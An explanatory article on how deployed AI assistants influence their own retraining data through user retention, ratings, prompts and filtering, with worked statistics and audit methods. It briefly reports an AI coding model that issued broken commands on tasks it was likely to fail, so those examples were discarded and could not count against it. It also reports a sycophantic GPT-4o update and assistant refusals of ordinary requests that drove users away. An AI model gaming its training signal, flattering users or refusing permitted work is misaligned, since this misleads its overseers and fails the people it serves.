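# Feedback loops when deployed AI models shape the data they are retrained on

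## How a deployed model comes to influence its own training data

The company behind an AI assistant such as ChatGPT records what people type, what the assistant answers and how people react, and trains later versions partly on this record, the deployment log. The log is a skewed sample of what the public wants because the current assistant has already shaped it. The assistant's answers led some users to stay and others to leave, drew conversations towards certain subjects, and gave people one particular style of answer to rate. Researchers call this effect of a deployed model on its later data *performativity*. Each cycle of deploying a model, collecting data from its use and training the next model on that data is a retraining round. The outcome over many rounds depends on how much of each effect carries over from one round to the next.

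### Training after the first training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of treating users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained after this stage. The model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

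Much of the grading ultimately comes from people. A rating is a judgment of one answer, usually a thumbs up or down. A pairwise preference is a choice between two answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Implicit signals are things users do without meaning to grade anything, such as sending another message or asking for the answer again.

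*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combined all of these in 15 versions of its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team logged, for instance, whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. It based its main reward on trained annotators' grades and ended up using user signals only to help choose which answers to train on. The deployed model still influenced those grades, because some of the conversations the annotators graded came from its live traffic.

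### Four routes back into the data

Suppose a company releases an assistant that gives unearned praise in 12 percent of its answers, up from 10 percent in the previous version, as an unintended side effect of another adjustment. The increase can affect the next training dataset by changing who uses the assistant, what they ask, how they judge the answers, and which records the company keeps.

Users who enjoy the praise come back more often and those who find it grating drift away, so the next log over-represents the first group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two online experiments with 1,604 participants on conflicts between people. Those who got an affirming answer rated their likelihood of using the model again 13 percent higher than those who got a critical one. The study later appeared in *Science* with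 more than 2,400 participants, and Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports a result in the same direction. These results don't transfer neatly to the example, because the experiments compared strong affirmation with outright disagreement, a much bigger gap than two percentage points, and measured what people said they would do.

A model's manner can also change what users ask it. Someone who found the assistant sympathetic while getting help with a spreadsheet may next ask about a quarrel with a sister, a subject that leaves far more room for flattery. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, though it did not show that the model's manner was the reason.

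A deployed model can also influence training in a less obvious way, through the prompts. In a chat, the prompt for each new answer includes the earlier answers, so the new model trains on prompts that contain the old model's style. Nie and colleagues tested this with emojis, removing them all from the text given to the reward model so that no answer could earn a higher score for having them. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of the conversation so far. Praise could plausibly spread from old answers to new ones in the same way.

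Users also shape training data through their ratings of a model's answers. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming answers 9 percent higher in quality. In Meta's production data, Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and good night, so a model that learns to predict thumbs-up also learns to favor flattery. The best-known production case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Among several other changes, it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model was so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not the result of an experiment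 that isolated the effect of the ratings. Small-scale user tests before the launch had looked good, as one would expect if the users in them liked being flattered.

Last, the company always filters the log before training on it, and what the filter keeps can depend on the model's behavior. If the filter favors long conversations, and flattered people talk longer, flattering conversations will make up more of the dataset even if nobody's opinion of them has changed. Meta had a similar problem when it selected prompts with low average reward scores to find difficult ones. Longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the rule over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

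The clearest case comes from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor's coding model, Composer, issues commands to tools, for example to read a file. The pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer came to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. The filtering rule created this loop without any involvement from users. The team fixed it by keeping those examples as failures.

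These routes may not matter equally. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that, in an idealized setting, changing how often each kind of input appears does not change the retrained model, provided that every kind still appears and the model is flexible enough to fit each one separately. Only a change in the outcomes themselves, here the verdicts, affects it. This result does not hold for a real assistant that cannot tell what sort of person is asking, because an influx of users who like praise then changes the average verdict on the same prompt. It also does not hold when some group disappears from the data altogether. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe loops in which a population supplies less data every round until it supplies none.

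### Loop gain

How much of the extra flattery comes back? The share of a change in the model that returns as a change in the next retrained model is the loop gain, and it enters a one-line rule:

next deviation = gain × present deviation + outside push

The rule follows from a simple setup in Hardt's paper, where the average outcome in the data is a fixed part *s* plus *b* times the current model's output *f*. The fixed part is the stable signal, which does not depend on the deployed model. For an assistant, it might be how useful a frank answer really is. A new model that fits this average exactly outputs *s* + *bf*. If *b* is not 1, retraining leaves exactly one output level unchanged, *s*/(1 − *b*). Subtracting that level from both sides shows that the new model's distance from it is *b* times the old model's distance, so *b* is the gain. The outside push is whatever else moves the model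 in a given round.

The example assumes that 10 percent is the level that reproduces itself, so the new assistant starts two points above it. The last column adds half a point each round, perhaps because a supplier's hand-written training examples are a little too polite.

| Loop gain | Excess after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 20 rounds, with the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
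| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.002 | about 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 13.5 | 42.1 |

If each round of retraining multiplies an accidental shift by 0.5 (a gain of 0.5), the shift disappears almost at once. At a gain of 0.9 it takes six or seven rounds to halve, and at 1.1 it doubles about every seven rounds. But after one round, the shifts at 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only 0.4 points, which is easy to miss when measurements are noisy.

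As the last column shows, a gain below 1 can still produce a large shift. A steady push settles at push/(1 − gain), so at a gain of 0.9, a push of half a point per round eventually produces a shift of five points. The linear rule cannot hold indefinitely, because no assistant can flatter in more than 100 percent of its answers. Time is measured in rounds, whose length varies widely between companies. Meta put out eight versions in about nine months after its public launch, and at that pace twenty rounds take nearly two years. At Cursor's fastest pace, they take about four days.

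With a positive gain, the loop reinforces itself, so flattery now leads to flattery later, even if less of it. With a negative gain, the loop corrects itself. If users tire of the praise and mark it down, the next version may come out blunter than the level that reproduces itself. At a gain of −0.5, the two-point excess becomes a one-point shortfall, then a half-point excess. If the gain is below −1, the swings grow. Fybish and Susnjak give medical examples of both signs. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies, which is a positive gain. The gain is negative when a forecast that a patient will return to hospital prompts a follow-up that keeps the patient at home.

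Emoji use in Nie and colleagues' model spiked at the eleventh and twelfth versions, then subsided after the team saw the figures and changed the annotation guidelines and the training data. They cite this as evidence that their process is self-correcting, but in terms of the recursion, the team's intervention was a negative outside push. Nothing in their account suggests that emoji use would have fallen if nobody had been watching.

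Much drift has nothing to do with the model. Students ask for essay help in exam season, and a new tax law brings tax questions. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each kind of drift. An aging population changes a hospital's patients whatever software it runs, while a triage system changes which patients arrive. Outside drift is a good reason to retrain. Drift comes from the model if the data would not have changed in the same way had the company left the old model in place. The growth in personal advice that OpenAI reported could be either kind.

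### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is a related problem that can arise when a model trains on text that it or its predecessors generated. Hardt cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among the work showing that repeated training of this kind can make models lose parts of the original distribution or otherwise degrade. Users don't have to react to the output for this to happen, because rare content drops out as each generation of model copies the output of the last.

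In the loop through users, a model influences the next one through people's reactions to it. Even if a company deleted every machine-written sentence from its training set, it could still pass the flattery on through users' ratings. Mixing in fresh human data, the usual remedy for collapse, also protects less here because that data consists of reactions to the model. The two problems overlap in practice. In Meta's pipeline, models write several answers to each logged prompt, and Meta trains on the one its reward model scores highest, so the training text is machine-written but its selection depends on people.

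### From economic forecasts to chatbots

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry that a prediction can change its own outcome to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what businesses and households do and so undermines itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. For example, if voters like to back a winner, a published forecast of 60 percent for a candidate might lead to a result of 64, and a forecast of 70 to a result of 67. As long as the result doesn't jump as the forecast changes, some forecast between 60 and 70 will come true once published. However, a forecaster who keeps revising won't necessarily arrive at it.

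Machine learning researchers mostly ignored feedback loops until predictions began to steer decisions about people. Predictive policing became the standard cautionary example, and Ensign and colleagues (2018) is the paper usually cited for it. Software sends patrols to districts with more recorded crime, the patrols record the crime they come across there, and the new records go into the next forecast. A district can therefore end up with more recorded crime than others without having more crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol, one such system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Either a runaway feedback loop or records that were biased from the start would produce that pattern.

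In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction. They called a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it induces leaves it unchanged, a definition that later work relies on. They also proved that retraining leads to a stable model when the model's influence on the data is weak enough. A stable model can still be a bad one, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe.

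### Who retrains on live use

Few companies have said plainly that they retrain models on data from their deployed versions, and fewer have said how often. Cursor is the most explicit and reports releasing a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Meta released eight public versions between August 2024 and April 2025, and its report gives a commercial reason to train on recent traffic. In a randomized test on live users, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic beat one trained on prompts from older versions by 10.6 percent on Meta's measure of how deeply users engage.

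OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models, but OpenAI has not said whether all five updates used this feedback, or how heavily it weighted the feedback in the update that made the model sycophantic.

Little has been published about the use of user data in training Elon Musk's Grok. Microsoft's catalog entry *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* lists "user/contractor data" among the training sources and adds that no public summary of the data is available. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk's SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, so the same company now owns a general-purpose model and the product with the fastest published retraining schedule.

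Companies routinely collect feedback on their AI products. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) catalogued the feedback forms of 32 generative AI products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. An outsider can tell from a thumb icon that a company wants ratings, but not whether those ratings will be used to train the next model or only shown on a dashboard.

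## Finding what the logs leave out

Most of what people ask an assistant never becomes a training example. Losing requests at random would do little harm, but bad answers can make people more likely to drop out, and then the next model trains mainly on the cases the current one handled well. This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the users and conversations that stayed in the log. To find it, an auditor has to follow questions from when people first have them to when they enter a training set, and count how many are lost at each step.

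### Where requests drop out

Someone might ask an assistant for help disputing a medical bill. The assistant might refuse because the question looks like a request for legal advice, and the user closes the window. Or it might answer badly, and the user rephrases twice and gives up. Even a user who gets a good answer may never rate it. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms were commonly hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would gain from them. If the user has opted out of training, the company can't train on the conversation, however informative it is. A filter may also discard data the company could have used, as Cursor's did with Composer's broken commands.

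Filters also affect the datasets that outside researchers use. WildChat is a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, but its public version leaves out conversations that a moderation system flagged. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studies how users react to refusals, and had to use a restricted version of WildChat to include the flagged conversations.

The hardest omission to detect is a request that users never send because an earlier model failed at something similar. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting what they had wanted from a ChatGPT conversation and how it went. One student got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well." In the company's log, this student would look like a satisfied user with easy questions. A model trained on that log gets fewer examples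 of the harder tasks the student gave up on.

A failure can stay hidden even when the user leaves a rating. The students gave their conversations an average of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23 percent of the 194 conversations had failed by their own account. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, found the answers inaccurate about a tenth of the time, and still gave a 4. The students chose which conversations to report, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students in general.

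### 85 percent or 72 percent?

Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and 720 are satisfied and 280 are not. Of the dissatisfied, 150 quit before rating it. Everyone else rates it. The log then has 720 good ratings and 130 bad ones, so the satisfaction rate in the log is 720/850, or 85 percent, while the true rate is 72 percent.

Because the model influences who leaves, this error can change with each release and make comparisons between versions misleading. Suppose the next version satisfies only 700 people, and 200 of the other 300 leave before rating. The logged satisfaction rate is then 700/800, or 87.5 percent. Actual satisfaction has fallen by two points, but the logged rate has risen by almost three, so a team that used the logged rate to choose between versions would choose the worse one. The team would also have fewer complaints to train on, 100 instead of 130, even though more people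 were dissatisfied.

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. Of the comments buyers left, 99 percent were positive, but they estimated that buyers were satisfied only 78.9 percent of the time. Another 20.4 percent were mildly dissatisfied and less likely to comment than satisfied buyers. The remaining 0.7 percent were very dissatisfied and more willing to comment.

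Dellarocas and Wood could estimate this because buyers and sellers rated each other. Each side could praise, complain or stay silent, and they used the frequency of each combination to estimate how often unhappy traders kept quiet. An assistant doesn't rate its users, so a company can't simply copy the method. The reasons for silence also differ, since an eBay buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. But their recommendation to report the number of silent transactions next to the ratings still applies.

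### Why more ratings don't help

With 850 ratings, the usual margin of error on the 85 percent estimate is about 2.4 points either way. With 85,000 ratings from the same kind of users, it shrinks to about a quarter of a point. The extra ratings make the company more confident in the estimate, but it is still 85 percent, which is wrong.

Some gaps in the data are easy to repair. If programmers rate half as often as other users, but satisfied and dissatisfied programmers rate equally often, the company can count each programmer's rating twice. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*, meaning that the chance of a rating doesn't depend on the verdict once you account for what the company has recorded, such as the topic. In the example above, it does depend on the verdict, so the data are *missing not at random*. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which develops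 ways to rank models from people's choices, notes that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate from such data without further assumptions or information.

The missing piece of information is how often dissatisfied users rate compared with satisfied ones:

true odds = odds in the log × (rating rate of the dissatisfied ÷ rating rate of the satisfied)

Here the odds are the number of satisfied users per dissatisfied user. In the log, the odds are 720/130, or 5.54. All the satisfied users left a rating, but only 46 percent of the dissatisfied users did, so the true odds are 5.54 × 0.46, or about 2.57, which means 72 percent of users were satisfied. The company sees only the 5.54. If dissatisfied users could be anywhere from a third to three times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied users, the log is consistent with any true satisfaction rate from 65 to 94 percent.

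Ratings may also understate a model's quality. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, expect dissatisfied users to rate more often, because people click when something breaks. They cite a deployed language model with 34 percent positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83 percent. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be between nine and ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. However, the 83 percent is a corrected estimate from an earlier publication of their method, and the core of that earlier method did badly in their new tests.

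In those tests, Morandi and Viswanathan took answers that GPT-4 had already graded, hid the grades, and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers. In the main test, 62 percent of the answers were good but only 26 percent of the ratings were positive. The earlier method's estimate of the share of good answers was off by 26 points. Another version assumed that about 7 percent of satisfied users rate answers and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. Its estimate was off by 8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 38 to 72 percent. When satisfied and dissatisfied users rated equally often, however, this version was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5.

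The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the assumption about who rates. Applying the same factor of two and a half to the 1,000 users above would move the estimate from 85 to 93 percent, further from the truth. A company can only count how many thumbs-down it gets per thumbs-up. This ratio depends on the quality of the answers as well as on who rates, so it doesn't provide the figures the correction needs, although Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can read them off any feedback channel.

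### What users do after a refusal

Comparing users whom the assistant refused with users whom it answered exaggerates the effect of refusals on whether users stay, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the assistant does. Kireyev's study avoids this bias by using the randomness in models' responses. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with nearly identical prompts, so one can compare how often users sent another message after each response.

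Kireyev applied this to logs of real conversations with 15 models, and had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user traffic. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no detectable effect. The adjustment makes a large difference for some models. For Koala-13B, an open chatbot, it reduced the raw gap of 21 points to 3.

Refusals can also make some users overrepresented in the log. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78 percent of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. A company that trains on those conversations will get much more data from people determined to get around refusals than from people who accepted them.

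Labeling the refusals costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, so most companies could run this analysis on their own logs. They would need to use their own because the results vary with the audience. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic but by 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts. Hidden differences between the prompts could still explain the results. The method also works poorly for a model that refuses very predictably, because it leaves few comparable prompts that the model answered. Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68 percent of risky prompts.

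Someone who leaves a conversation may or may not leave the product. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals during mental-health conversations, found that some people came to accept the refusal, one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, and others abandoned the system. A log that ends at the refusal looks the same in all these cases.

### How people adapt their prompts

People who keep using the model learn what it can do and change their requests to suit it. The log then contains the requests they thought worth making to that model, in wording they had found to work.

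*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on whether people write different prompts for a more capable image generator. The 1,893 participants each had at least ten tries to reproduce a picture, and the best fifth earned a bonus. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and their images came closer to the target.

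To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced only about half of the improvement. The other half appeared only with prompts that people had written while using DALL-E 3, and those prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. A company that tests a new model on old prompts can therefore underestimate it badly. If it also trains on them, it has few examples of what people will ask for once they learn what the new model can do. Using a model to write the missing prompts may not solve this. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, and this removed 58 percent of the improvement over DALL-E 2.

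People seem to explore much less outside an experiment with a cash bonus. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated each task from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you," in 139,535 sessions from 7,955 WildChat users, who are not typical of the public. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, but most of their wording habits formed within three to five sessions, and they settled on only two to four ways of phrasing a request.

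People also tended to keep using phrases from their early sessions. Those who used a word such as "please" or "help" in their first five sessions later used it roughly 5 to 50 times more often than those who had not. For an arbitrary letter or a comma, the ratio was only about 2. Part of the difference must come from habits people already had, such as politeness. The link remained when Zhu and colleagues allowed for differences between users, but they don't claim that early use caused later use.

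Users whose early wording varied more also stayed longer. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, each 0.01 increase in the average difference between a user's first few sessions was associated with a stay about 5 percent longer. A log made up mostly of long-term users will therefore under-represent people who tried one way of asking and left. The data cannot show whether experimenting more would have kept them.

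A new model can lead people to experiment with their wording again. After 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became about as varied as that of newcomers. These people chose to switch, so they may have been unusually curious. But if the pattern holds more widely, prompts from the first days after a release will be a poor guide to what people send a month later.

### Auditing the funnel

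The simplest check is to count how many requests survive each step on the way to the training set, separately for each topic and model version. Here is a hypothetical count for two topics:

| Requests remaining | Coding | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by users | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered, not refused | 7,900 | 1,600 |
| From users who allow training | 6,320 | 960 |
| Rated | 316 | 24 |
| Kept by the filters | 300 | 12 |

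Health questions make up 20 percent of the requests but only 4 percent of the training examples. The last two steps, rating and filtering, explain more of this gap than refusals do, although refusals are the most visible loss. Health users rate responses half as often as coding users, and the filters then remove half of the rated health examples but only 5 percent of the coding ones. The team should look at those two steps first.

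Funnel counts are easy to produce if each request keeps the same identifier throughout the pipeline. Otherwise, engineers first have to match records across several systems. The counts can't show why someone left, and they omit requests that people never sent. A short conversation isn't a reliable sign of failure either. In the pilot by Ojewale and colleagues, 12 percent of single-prompt conversations failed, compared with 30 percent of those with follow-ups.

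To find out why people left, the company has to ask them. An exit survey on the cancellation page costs very little, but it misses people who stop opening the app without cancelling. Contacting a random sample of users who have gone quiet takes staff time and perhaps a small payment, and it reaches only people who left contact details and are willing to answer. Useful questions include what they were trying to do, whether they managed it, and what they use now.

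Questions like these can also uncover what happens outside the chat. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) tracked how people work with its assistant, Claude, but could observe only 11 of the 24 relevant behaviors. When Claude produced something like code or a document, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation, but they may have been testing the result elsewhere. The study also covered only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out anyone who gave up after the first answer.

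Another check is to run abandoned prompts through the new model and have people grade the answers. This can show whether the new model would have helped the users who left, and it mainly takes graders' time. It works well only for opening messages, because later messages respond to what the old model wrote. The results may also understate the new model's performance, for the reason Jahani and colleagues found.

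Using an AI model as the grader is cheaper but risky. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two chose the fixed one just 34 percent of the time for a large model's revisions and 54 percent for a small model's. These figures are rough because another AI check decided which answers counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators.

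Finally, the company can calculate bounds on the true satisfaction rate by assuming that the users who gave no rating were all unhappy, then that they were all happy. In the example with 1,000 users, 720 gave good ratings, 130 gave bad ones and 150 left without rating, so satisfaction is between 72 and 87 percent. This calculation needs no new data and no assumption about who rates. Suppose the company then contacts 50 of the 150 at random, and 30 reply, all of them unhappy. Even if the other 20 were all happy, at most 40 percent of those contacted were satisfied. Ignoring sampling error, the same limit applies to all 150, which narrows the range to between 72 and 78 percent.

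In practice, far fewer users leave ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan put the feedback rate in production at 0.5 to 5 percent. If only 50 of the 1,000 users rate, and 42 of them are positive, the bounds run from 4 to 99 percent, which is too wide to be useful. The company would do better to survey a random sample of all its users, including those who have left. If it contacts 200, and 115 of the 160 who reply are satisfied, the true satisfaction rate lies between 57.5 and 77.5 percent, again ignoring sampling error.

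## Separating a changed user population from changed users

When an assistant drives away the users it serves badly, the next model fits those who stayed and may serve people like those who left even worse. Their departure also shifts the averages in the log, just as a change in everybody's tastes would. A company that confuses the two may conclude that its users have come to want what the assistant already does, when the users who wanted something else have left.

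### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this process for any system that a company retrains on its own users. The users belong to groups with different needs, and the size of each group follows one rule:

next users = present users × share who stay + newcomers

The share of users in a group who stay falls as the model's error for that group rises. Retraining minimizes average error over current users, so larger groups have more influence on the next model.

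Suppose 60 percent of an assistant's users want short answers, scored 0, and 40 percent want long ones, scored 1. The assistant gives everyone the same answer, the mean of what its current users want, which is 0.4. Each group keeps a fraction of its members equal to 1 minus its squared error, and no new users arrive. The short-answer group has an error of 0.4, so 84 percent of its members stay. The long-answer group has an error of 0.6, so only 64 percent stay.

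| Retraining rounds | Model's answer | Short-answer users | Long-answer users | Minority share | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 50.4 | 25.6 | 34% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 44.7 | 14.3 | 24% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 42.0 | 6.1 | 13% | 0.11 |

Minority users' share of the population shrinks faster each round because the model fits these users less and less well. Meanwhile, the average error falls, so a team that tracks only average satisfaction will think the assistant is improving.

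Newcomers can keep the long-answer minority from shrinking if their preferences match those of the people who left. In the first round, 9.6 short-answer users and 14.4 long-answer users leave. To keep the minority at 40 percent, 14.4 of the 24 replacements, or 60 percent, must want long answers. If 24 people arrive each round in the original 60/40 mix, the minority still shrinks, to 24 percent after three rounds, compared with 13 percent without newcomers.

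Even when newcomers arrive in the right numbers, the balance is unstable. If the minority starts at 39 percent instead of 40, with the same 14.4 long-answer and 9.6 short-answer users arriving every round, the one-point shortfall grows by about a fifth per round, a loop gain of roughly 1.2. The balance is more stable when people also come and go for reasons unrelated to the model. If half of the users who would otherwise have stayed leave each round because they finish a course or change jobs, and newcomers arrive steadily in the original mix, the minority settles at about 34 percent, because most of the audience is always new.

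All of this assumes that the assistant gives both groups the same answer. If the prompts showed which users wanted a long answer, a flexible enough model could satisfy both groups, and by Hardt's theorem their relative sizes would not matter.

Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this kind of instability can arise even when the groups start out equal in size and equally well served. It happens when improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the others and users react strongly enough to errors. In one of their simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and each gained 1,000 newcomers per round. Random fluctuations upset this balance, and after 500 rounds one group had almost vanished from the training data.

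Hashimoto and colleagues' evidence from people is less direct, because they simulated users leaving instead of observing it. They built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They paid 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to retype tweets in one of the two dialects, asked whether they would keep using the system, and used the answers to simulate later rounds. In the simulation, about 70 percent of the minority-dialect users stayed with ordinary training, and about 85 percent stayed with a method that gives extra weight to the examples the model handles worst. The method needs no group labels, but it also gives extra weight to examples that look hard only because they are noisy or malicious.

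For language assistants, researchers have tested the two halves of this loop separately. Kireyev found in logs that some refusals make users less likely to continue. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested in the laboratory whether a model trained on one group's prompts serves another group worse. They divided WildChat users into eight groups by date of first appearance and number of prompts per day, then trained three open models on each group's prompts and the answers from OpenAI's models. On another group's prompts, these models lost about 87 percent of comparisons with models trained on that group's prompts and won 2 percent.

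The heaviest users often send the same template with small changes, so the winning models may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. This probably matters more than an ordinary change of audience. When Seegmiller and Preum instead split the data by month, so that the two models' training periods overlapped, the model trained on older data lost 44 percent of comparisons and won 37 percent.

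### Dividing up a changed average

Suppose coding makes up 10 percent of casual users' requests and 40 percent of heavy users' requests. If casual users send 80 percent of all requests and heavy users 20 percent, coding makes up 16 percent of the log. If the mix moves to 60/40, that average rises to 22 percent, even though both kinds of user behave exactly as before. If the new log shows 24 percent, the other 2 points must come from changed behavior within the groups. The general formula adds up two terms for each group:

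change in average = sum of (change in group's share × its old rate) + sum of (group's new share × change in its rate)

The first sum is the composition effect, which is −0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 6 points. The second is the change within groups, which is 2 points. The group shares must count requests, not people, because a heavy user contributes far more requests to the log than a casual one.

The split between changed behavior and changed mix depends partly on a convention. If the extra 2 points came entirely from heavy users, their coding rate must have risen from 40 to 45 percent. The formula above multiplies this rise by their new share of 40 percent, which assigns 2 points to behavior and 6 to the mix. Multiplying it by their old share of 20 percent would assign 1 point to behavior and 7 to the mix. Both versions add up to 8 points, so a company should choose one and use it for every release.

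A change within a group is also not necessarily a within-user change. This year's heavy users may be different people from last year's, with different habits. Conversely, a casual user who takes up coding and becomes a heavy user counts as a change in the mix, although the same person has changed. If the company can link requests to accounts, it can avoid both problems by following the individuals. Here is how the same rise from 16 to 24 percent might break down:

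| Requests counted | Coding share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old log, everyone | 16% | |
| Old log, only people who later stayed | 18% | +2 from departures |
| New log, the same people | 20% | +2 from changed behavior |
| New log, everyone | 24% | +4 from arrivals |

In this example, the people who left had sent a quarter of the old requests and rarely asked about code, while the newcomers send 40 percent of the new requests and often ask about it. Only the departures row shows the kind of loss that Hashimoto and colleagues modeled, and a single number for the composition effect would hide that loss.

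### Did Copilot's users change?

The best production evidence on this question comes from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users who first appeared between April and September 2024, after at least three months with no recorded activity. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to fifty or more, so that the many people who tried the chatbot once wouldn't dominate the sample. They used a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track changes in the whole user population.

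The user population changed a good deal in six months. Simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, while text generation rose from 6 to 12 percent and more complex research from 13 to 19 percent. Messages per conversation rose by about half.

Individual habits were mostly stable. Over a person's time on the service, their sentences grew 6 to 10 percent longer and their task completion rose by at most 2 percent. The same measures changed about three times as much across the population. Individual and population trends sometimes moved in opposite directions. For example, people active on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population's conversations got longer.

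To find out why, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users by when they joined, looking only at people active on one to four days, who had little time to change. The later arrivals already showed the habits the population was moving towards, so new users had driven the trend. Heavy users also differed from light users from early on, asking for more complex and professional work, so practice doesn't explain most of that difference. The gaps between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

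The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding that individual users stayed the same, because a person who joined in August had at most two months in which to change, while the population had six. Averages can also hide people who changed in opposite directions. The completion figures are rough. An AI model labeled the conversations, and when two human annotators checked a sample of such labels from WildChat, they agreed with each other on only 62 percent. The study also could not show whether Copilot's behavior had attracted the new kind of user.

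One larger individual change was that Copilot users pursued 10 to 30 percent fewer kinds of task and subject towards the end of their recorded use than at the beginning. A company that trains mainly on its established users therefore gets a narrower range of requests from each of them. But Zhu and colleagues found that as each WildChat user's wording settled, it did not move closer to other people's, so the average style in a log still depends on who is in it, even after everyone's wording has settled.

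*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that non-work messages grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within existing signup cohorts (groups of people who joined at about the same time), and the rest came from differences between cohorts. OpenAI attributes the growing activity of these cohorts to better models and to people finding new uses. Any growth caused by better models would be an effect of the deployed system on its own later data.

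The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different products and habits. But they do mean that a company can't assume newcomers caused its own drift just because they caused Copilot's. A cohort's mix of uses can also change without any member changing what they use the assistant for, if the people who used it for work leave or those who use it for personal matters start sending more messages.

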